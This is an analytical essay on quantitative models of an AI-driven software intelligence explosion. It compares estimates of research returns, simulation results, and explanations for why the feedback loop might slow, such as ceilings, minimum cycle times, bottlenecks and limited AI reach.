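The model's equations give a speed-up of 15. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 30^0.5, or 5.5. The second factor is larger because one fast researcher does not duplicate a colleague's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central value of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements. Doubling the speed-up would make everything happen twice as fast, but would not change how many doublings take place before progress slows.

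The estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's measurements of image-recognition software, and then goes through five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable (×2) | 2.8 |
| Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning (×1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger hardware (×9/16) | 1.7 |
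| Progress before full automation uses up some of the headroom | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is Epoch AI's doubling time for image recognition, nine months, divided by the 16 months that OpenAI found by holding accuracy at AlexNet's level.

The final r is close to its starting value only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The doubling for more capable researchers is especially speculative, because it requires judging how many ordinary copies a smarter AI is worth. Davidson and Houlden checked their result by leaving out capability and counting only gains in how efficiently AI runs, and got a value between 1 and 2. They also cite Epoch AI's estimates for older kinds of software, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for SAT solvers. These estimates are compatible with 1.2, but also with other values on either side of 1.

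The forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a newer estimate of r for efficiency alone of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. If r started at 1.07 and fell in a straight line to zero, progress would accelerate for only 7% of the distance to the limit, or about three doublings.

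### Lowering r for progress before automation

The last adjustment uses the straight-line rule. If software is now 10 OOMs from its ceiling and r is 1.7, r falls by 0.17 for each OOM of progress. Davidson and Houlden expect about three OOMs of progress by 2030, which lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2.

The distance of 10 OOMs conflicts with the paper's own figure of 14 OOMs from 2025 software. With 14 OOMs, r would fall by only 0.12 per OOM and would still be about 1.3 when full automation arrives. Progress would then accelerate for a quarter of the remaining distance instead of a sixth.

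A faster pace before full automation would have the opposite effect. If software gained one OOM a year, as Anson Ho now estimates, it would gain five by 2030. Under the original rule, r would then fall to 0.85 and progress would never accelerate on its own. But a faster pace could also mean that the returns to research are higher than 1.7 today, so it is unclear whether the faster estimate should raise or lower the final figure.

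### Results of the full simulation

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from chosen ranges.

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

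Every distance in the range is equally likely. For the other inputs, two intervals are equally likely if the ratio of their upper end to their lower end is the same, so r is as likely to be between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6.

In 57% of runs, software improvements produced at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within one year. In 18% of runs, they produced at least ten. Each year of overall AI progress equals two years of software progress, so reaching the three-year mark takes six years' worth of software progress in one year. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

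The chosen ranges largely explain the 57%. Three years of progress requires 24 doublings of software. If r stayed at 1, this would take an initial speed-up of at least six, which has a probability of 60%. The probability that r starts above 1 is about 58%. A higher initial speed-up can make up for a lower starting r, and vice versa, so the result is slightly above one half.

Ten years of progress in one year also requires a distant ceiling. The ceiling has a 60% probability of being more than ten years of progress away, and multiplying this by the 58% for r gives 35%. A reader ran the online version of the model with r held constant until software reached the ceiling, and got a 33% probability of ten years of progress in one year. The steady fall in r therefore accounts for most of the difference between about a third and the published 18%.

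A higher limit on efficiency gains mainly affects the most extreme outcomes. When Davidson allowed for gains of up to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the human brain instead of 10, the probability of three years of progress in one hardly changed, while the probability of ten years of progress in one rose by about 10 percentage points. Fifteen years of progress within four months went from practically impossible to about 10% likely.

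The published results also suggest that the conversion to 44 doublings is incomplete. If software doubles every three months and supplies half of all progress, one year of total progress equals eight doublings of software. Forty-four doublings would then equal only 5.5 years of progress. Even the highest ceiling, 64 doublings, would allow only eight years, so no run could have reached ten.

The likely explanation is that the rule of four doublings a year refers to effective compute, and Davidson and Houlden elsewhere count each doubling of effective compute as equal to two doublings of software. The central distance would then be 88 doublings. Progress would accelerate over the same fraction of the distance, but software would double about 35 times in the first year of the central case instead of 26, which is 4.4 years of progress instead of 3.2.

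### Retraining and a gradual start

The basic model ignores the time it takes to train each new AI system from scratch. In one variant, Davidson and Houlden assume that whenever the pace of software progress doubles, training runs must become half as long. Developers can do this by using one doubling of software to shorten training instead of improving the AI. If software previously had to double five times before the pace doubled, it now has to double six times. The same rule makes the slowdown milder, because slower progress leaves more time for training.

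In another variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. It starts by making progress 10% faster and reaches the full speed-up after the company's hardware has grown about 4,000-fold. Since this simulation covers the years before full automation, Davidson and Houlden remove their earlier adjustment for those years, raising the median r from 1.2 back to 1.7 and the median distance from 11 years back to 14.

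| Simulation | 3 years of progress within 1 year | 3 years within 4 months | 10 years within 1 year | 10 years within 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With a gradual start | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

Retraining makes almost no difference. The differences of one or two percentage points are about what random sampling could produce, since another run of the main model gave 56% and 17% for the results within a year.

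The variant with a gradual start nearly doubles the probability of ten years of progress in one year. This is surprising because earlier AI systems should use up some of the easy improvements. Davidson explains that the variant's higher r and more distant ceiling matter more than its gradual start, and that with unchanged inputs it would give slower progress than the main model. The result mostly shows how sensitive the forecast is to these two inputs. It also suggests that the main model's allowance for earlier progress may be too large.

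### Does r fall in a straight line?

Davidson and Houlden say their assumption that returns fall in a straight line could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while software is still far from the ceiling, for example because further progress requires huge experiments that the company cannot run. They might also stay near their present level until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling.

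The following comparison is a new calculation with their equations, not one of their results. It uses the central speed-up of 8, p = 0.3 and 44 doublings, and follows three possible paths for r:

- Early collapse: r falls to 0.4 over the first two OOMs (8 doublings) and stays there.
- Straight line: r falls by the same amount at every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.
- Late collapse: r keeps its starting value until the last OOM (4 doublings), then falls to zero.

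The table shows how many times software doubles in the first year.

| Starting r | Early collapse | Straight line | Late collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 14 | 26 | All 44, in 8.6 months |
| 1.7 | 15 | 37 | All 44, in 4.5 months |
| 3.6 | 17 | All 44, in 3.4 months | All 44, in 2.7 months |

If r collapses early, its starting value hardly matters. Tripling it from 1.2 to 3.6 adds only three doublings in the first year, and none of the three cases reaches the 24 doublings that count as three years of progress. If r collapses late, software reaches the ceiling within nine months even when r starts at 1.2. The path of r can therefore matter more than its starting value, which is what researchers have mostly tried to measure.

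The gap between these cases widens if the limit is 88 doublings away. With r starting at 1.2, the first year would bring about 2.4 years of progress if r collapses early, 4.4 years if it falls in a straight line and 11 years if it collapses late.

Models that keep r constant most resemble the late-collapse case. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held back research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. In the central straight-line case, after the initial jump, the pace never rises by more than about a sixth. The tenfold figure applies only if r barely falls over the first 1.5 years.

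Davidson has said that the straight line is probably too optimistic about long accelerations. In his example, r is 4 today and the ceiling is 15 OOMs away. On the straight line, r stays above 1 for more than 11 of those OOMs, but he thinks there is a good chance that r would fall below 1 after only a few. A high r today shows that improvements are easy to find now, but it is weak evidence about how easy they will be to find many OOMs later.

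Older fields give mixed evidence about when returns collapse. Matrix multiplication went through something like an early collapse, while the maximum subarray problem came closer to a late one. Returns in matrix multiplication also recovered suddenly when a new approach appeared, which none of the three paths allows for. If AI researchers could find similar new approaches, r might fall below 1 and later rise above it again.

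In principle, researchers could test whether r falls in a straight line by measuring it repeatedly as software improves. If r is 1.7 now and the ceiling is 14 OOMs away, then r should fall to about 1.3 over the next three OOMs. But both values lie well inside the interval of 0.45 to 2.52 around Tadepalli's estimate, so current methods could not detect the change.

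## Models in which the loop slows in other ways

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the feedback loop slows because r falls in a straight line to zero at the ceiling. Papers published in 2026 describe other ways acceleration could end, some far below any ceiling. Each round of improvement may take a minimum time, one part of the system may hold back the rest, or AI may run out of improvements it can find.

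### Lower ceilings and S-curves

The published estimates of 11 to 14 orders of magnitude of headroom refer to the best software that could exist. Ord points out that a loop could stop at a lower ceiling. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program for the same chips. The available training data may lack information that people rarely write down, in which case AI could not learn some skills from it. The AI that starts the loop may also have weaknesses that it cannot overcome by itself.

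Ord also lists limits that would remain even with perfect software. Even the best silicon chip may be far from the physical limits of computation, and the solar system has only one star to supply energy. An ideal reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system.

To show how growth might level off, Ord starts with exponential growth and subtracts a damping term:

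Increase in A per unit of time = kA − kA²/K

A is capability, k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. The second term is negligible while A is small. It halves the growth rate when A reaches half of K and reduces it to zero at K, so A follows an S-curve.

This slowdown comes very late when measured in OOMs. The growth rate is still 99% of its initial value two OOMs below the ceiling, and 90% one OOM below. If the ceiling were 11 OOMs up, almost all the slowing would happen in the last OOM, much as in the late-collapse case in the previous section. The slowdown can come even later if growth is faster than exponential. If growth is proportional to A², a similar damping term reduces it by only 1% one OOM below the ceiling.

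Ord does not claim that AI would follow this particular curve. The damping term could take other forms and become important much earlier, for example if AI systems grew so complex that they became hard to improve. No measurements show which form is right.

### A minimum time per cycle

An AI system has to produce a better successor before that successor can start work on the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Otherwise only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, and their finite improvements add up to a finite total. Most models of the loop leave this condition out because they treat progress as continuous.

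A minimum generation time can end acceleration early. Suppose each cycle doubles software efficiency, the first takes 120 days, and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many doublings would fit into 240 days. If no cycle can take less than 30 days, the cycles stop getting shorter after the third, when software is only eight times as efficient as at the start. Efficiency would then double every 30 days, and gaining 11 orders of magnitude would take about three years and four months in total.

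This example assumes every cycle brings the same proportional gain. If each cycle added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear once the generation time reached its floor. If the proportional gain kept rising, progress would continue to accelerate but could not become infinite in a finite time.

The length of the cycle depends on what AI is improving. Ord estimates that it ranges from seconds for the programs around a model to months for pretraining and decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the model itself also improves. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining, but they know of no direct evidence on how far this could go. Davidson and Houlden's simulation with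 retraining sets no minimum length for training runs, which can keep getting shorter as progress speeds up.

Ord thinks the following sequence is plausible:

- **Phase 0:** People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI does more and more of the work, which shortens the cycles. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
- **Phase 2:** The cycles cannot get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in phase 0.
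- **Phase 3:** Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

Acceleration happens only in phase 1, but most of the progress could come in phase 2. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, software initially doubles every 11.4 days. At that pace, all 44 doublings would take about 16 months. If r instead falls in a straight line, getting three quarters of the way takes about three years. Ord's phase 2 is faster because he assumes that each cycle brings the same proportional gain until the ceiling is near. If improvements become harder to find before then, phase 2 would slow down too.

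### One part holds back the rest

An AI system combines many algorithms, and AI may be much better at improving some of them than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is the efficiency of the whole system, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so each fraction is a cost. Suppose the whole system costs 1 unit, of which 0.1 goes to a process that AI cannot improve and 0.9 to one that it can. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, its cost falls to 0.09 and the total to 0.19, so the whole system becomes only 5.3 times as efficient.

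The table extends this example to a feedback loop in which r is 3 for the process AI can improve and research effort grows in proportion to the efficiency of the whole system.

| Gain in the process AI can improve | Gain in the whole system | Effect of a further 1% gain on the whole system | Pace of overall progress compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.90% | 1× |
| 4.5× | 3.3× | 0.67% | 1.5× |
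| 10× | 5.3× | 0.47% | 1.3× |
| 100× | 9.2× | 0.08% | 0.2× |
| Unlimited | 10× | 0% | 0× |

Even with an r of 3, overall progress accelerates for only half an order of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. Another could begin if AI learned to improve the other process. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test.

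A growth spurt can also end because the process that AI is improving reaches its own limit. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. Such a gain can make r look higher than it will be later. Suppose efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r equals 1, and better use of the chips contributes a factor of 1.4 to the yearly gain in efficiency. After two years, the chips run at their peak speed. The same growth in research then brings only a 2.1-fold gain a year, and r falls to 0.68.

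Cunningham and colleagues also consider a loop that keeps running but produces only narrow improvements. AI could keep getting better at optimising algorithms while a shortage of data held back its other abilities. Growth in algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, but growth in the AI's usefulness to the wider economy might not.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If r is about 1, as they assume, each point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive by early 2026, after a rise of about 16 points. That is 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They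 also think the effect of each point is growing. But a fall in r would raise the threshold. If r were 0.5, each point would have to make research about 31% more productive.

### Two conditions for acceleration

Most models of the loop measure research labour with a single number. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoids this by dividing research into tasks, some of which only people can do. The tasks depend on one another, so rapid progress on some cannot fully make up for slow progress on the rest.

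For progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, two conditions must hold:

- **Efficiency:** AI must become efficient enough at the tasks it can already do. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the work that a given amount of computing power can do.
- **Capability:** AI must learn new tasks fast enough. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the amount of research that would be possible if AI labour were unlimited and only the remaining human tasks held it back.

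Meeting only one of the conditions is not enough. If people were still needed for half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would make research only about six times as productive as people working alone, under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks can replace one another. If AI learned every task but never became more efficient, the fixed stock of chips would supply a fixed amount of labour, and progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

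Tadepalli estimates the return for each condition from recent trends. For efficiency, he combines estimates of how fast models become more efficient to run or train, which gives a 2.5-fold gain a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. He divides the logarithm of the efficiency gain by the logarithm of staff growth, which gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. He estimates that each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that previously only people could do. Just under half of the horizon's growth comes from software, and only that part would continue if hardware were fixed.

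| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulation runs in which the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both returns above 1 | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He considers the finding that efficiency has the lower of the two returns in 80% of runs firmer. Better data on efficiency would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

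The model has no ceiling and its elasticities are constant, so progress eventually accelerates without limit in any run that meets both conditions. A small decline in the efficiency return could change that. A return of 1.07 has to fall by only 6.5% to reach 1. If it fell by 1% with every doubling of efficiency, it would reach 1 after about seven doublings, or two orders of magnitude. At the upper end of the interval, 2.52, the return would have to fall by 60%, taking more than 90 doublings at the same rate.

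A slightly slower trend could produce the same decline. If efficiency improved 2.36-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, with the same growth in research staff, the return to research would already be 1.

An explosion with a return of 1.07 would also begin gradually. In the simple loop where twice the software means twice the research, each doubling would take about 4% less time than the one before. After ten doublings, or three orders of magnitude, progress would be only about 57% faster than at the start. In practice, the exact threshold matters less than how far the return is above or below 1 and how quickly it changes.

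Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which might limit progress even if both conditions held. It also never reaches full automation, because people always do some of the tasks, though their share shrinks. If AI became better than the best people at choosing research directions, that would appear in the model only as a gain in efficiency on an existing task.

### Improvements out of reach

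AI may also find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree, where each apple is an improvement to an algorithm. A robot picks quickly but can reach only the low branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. The low apples are the improvements that AI can find.

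If s is the share of apples within the robot's reach, their equation is:

Apples left = s × e^(−hH − aR) + (1 − s) × e^(−hH)

H is spending on people, R is spending on the robot, and h and a are the rates at which people and the robot find apples. Spending on the robot appears only in the first term because it cannot affect the high apples.

Suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples and, for the same money, finds them ten times as fast as a person does. The table uses invented rates of h = 0.1 and a = 1 per million dollars.

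| Spending | Found by AI alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 25% | 10% |
| $2 million | 35% | 18% |
| $5 million | 40% | 39% |
| $10 million | 40% | 63% |

AI is far ahead at first, but people overtake it after about $5 million of spending. The best plan is to spend the first $1.8 million on AI and the rest on people. AI saves money on the easy improvements but does not help people find the hard ones any faster. Each new generation of models therefore brings a jump in progress instead of a lasting increase in its pace.

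More copies of the same AI cannot solve this problem, because they all have the same reach. This is the main difference from Eth and Davidson's toy model, in which twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training program in two days. About 20 worked, and together they made training 11% faster. Most were small adjustments, and Karpathy said the agent was not yet doing novel research.

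A feedback loop can still start if the improvements AI finds make it capable of finding harder ones. Suppose a new model can find 10 improvements that the previous one could not. If those 10 make the next model capable enough to find 12 more, progress accelerates. If each set of improvements instead leads to only half as many new ones, the total can never exceed 20, however many harder improvements remain. The result depends on how many improvements are just beyond what AI can currently find. The loop could stop where there are too few, and people would then have to get AI past that point.

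Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept. It assumes that each generation finds everything within its reach, and that discoveries by people do not create new opportunities for AI. It also leaves out collaboration between people and AI, which may be the most productive arrangement. Their model applies best to the period before full automation, since an AI that could do all the work of human researchers would reach at least as far as they do.

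### Telling the causes apart

A slowdown would look much the same in a chart of overall progress whatever its cause, but more detailed measurements could distinguish between the explanations.

| Cause | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Software is near its ceiling | People and AI both find less in every part of the system, and more capable models do not help |
| Cycles have reached a minimum length | The time between generations stops falling, but each generation still brings large gains |
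| One part holds back the rest | The part that is not improving uses a growing share of all computation |
| Efficiency returns are below 1 | AI keeps learning new tasks, but the cost of tasks it can already do falls too slowly |
| AI's reach is limited | AI's gains level off while people's continue, then resume with a more capable model |

The NanoGPT speedrun best fits a model in which AI agents can find only some of the possible improvements. People have kept finding improvements at a roughly steady cost, and METR estimates that their work was worth about $250,000 in total. The best AI agents levelled off after gaining only 1% to 1.5%. One agent tried about 650 versions, most of which rearranged the same few settings. Slow experiments cannot explain why the agents levelled off, because a training run takes less than two minutes. People's continuing progress also suggests that training time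 has not reached its minimum.

However, METR's result may underestimate what AI can do. The agents started from a program that already included some improvements made by AI, so some of the easiest gains were no longer available. METR also did not test several newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder.

A better test would start the same agent from two equally fast programs, one improved only by people and the other partly by AI. If limited reach is the problem, the agent should gain more from the program that only people had improved. If both programs are close to the floor, it should make little difference who improved them. METR tried starting agents from an older program, but found that the agents' training data included later solutions.

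Matrix multiplication illustrates both a limited reach and a floor. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) included the matrix multiplication exponent among seven measures of algorithmic progress, none of which showed a clear acceleration. Humans proved every improvement in the exponent that METR recorded. OpenAI's model then lowered it sharply that autumn, as we would expect if the model had a greater reach than earlier AI systems. The proof that no method can do better ended progress on the exponent for good, however capable AI becomes.

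Charts of AI capability are less informative. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and found strong evidence of recent acceleration in three of them, apparently caused by reasoning models. A single new method could bend the curve in the same way as the start of a feedback loop, so only later data can show whether the acceleration continues. Ord shows that even exact measurements of returns over a limited range cannot establish whether a loop will explode, because that also depends on returns at levels AI has not reached.

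AI companies already have much of the information that would help. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on the computation used to train recent models and on how research spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Estimates of r that count only human researchers leave out this growth in research effort, so they could overstate returns.
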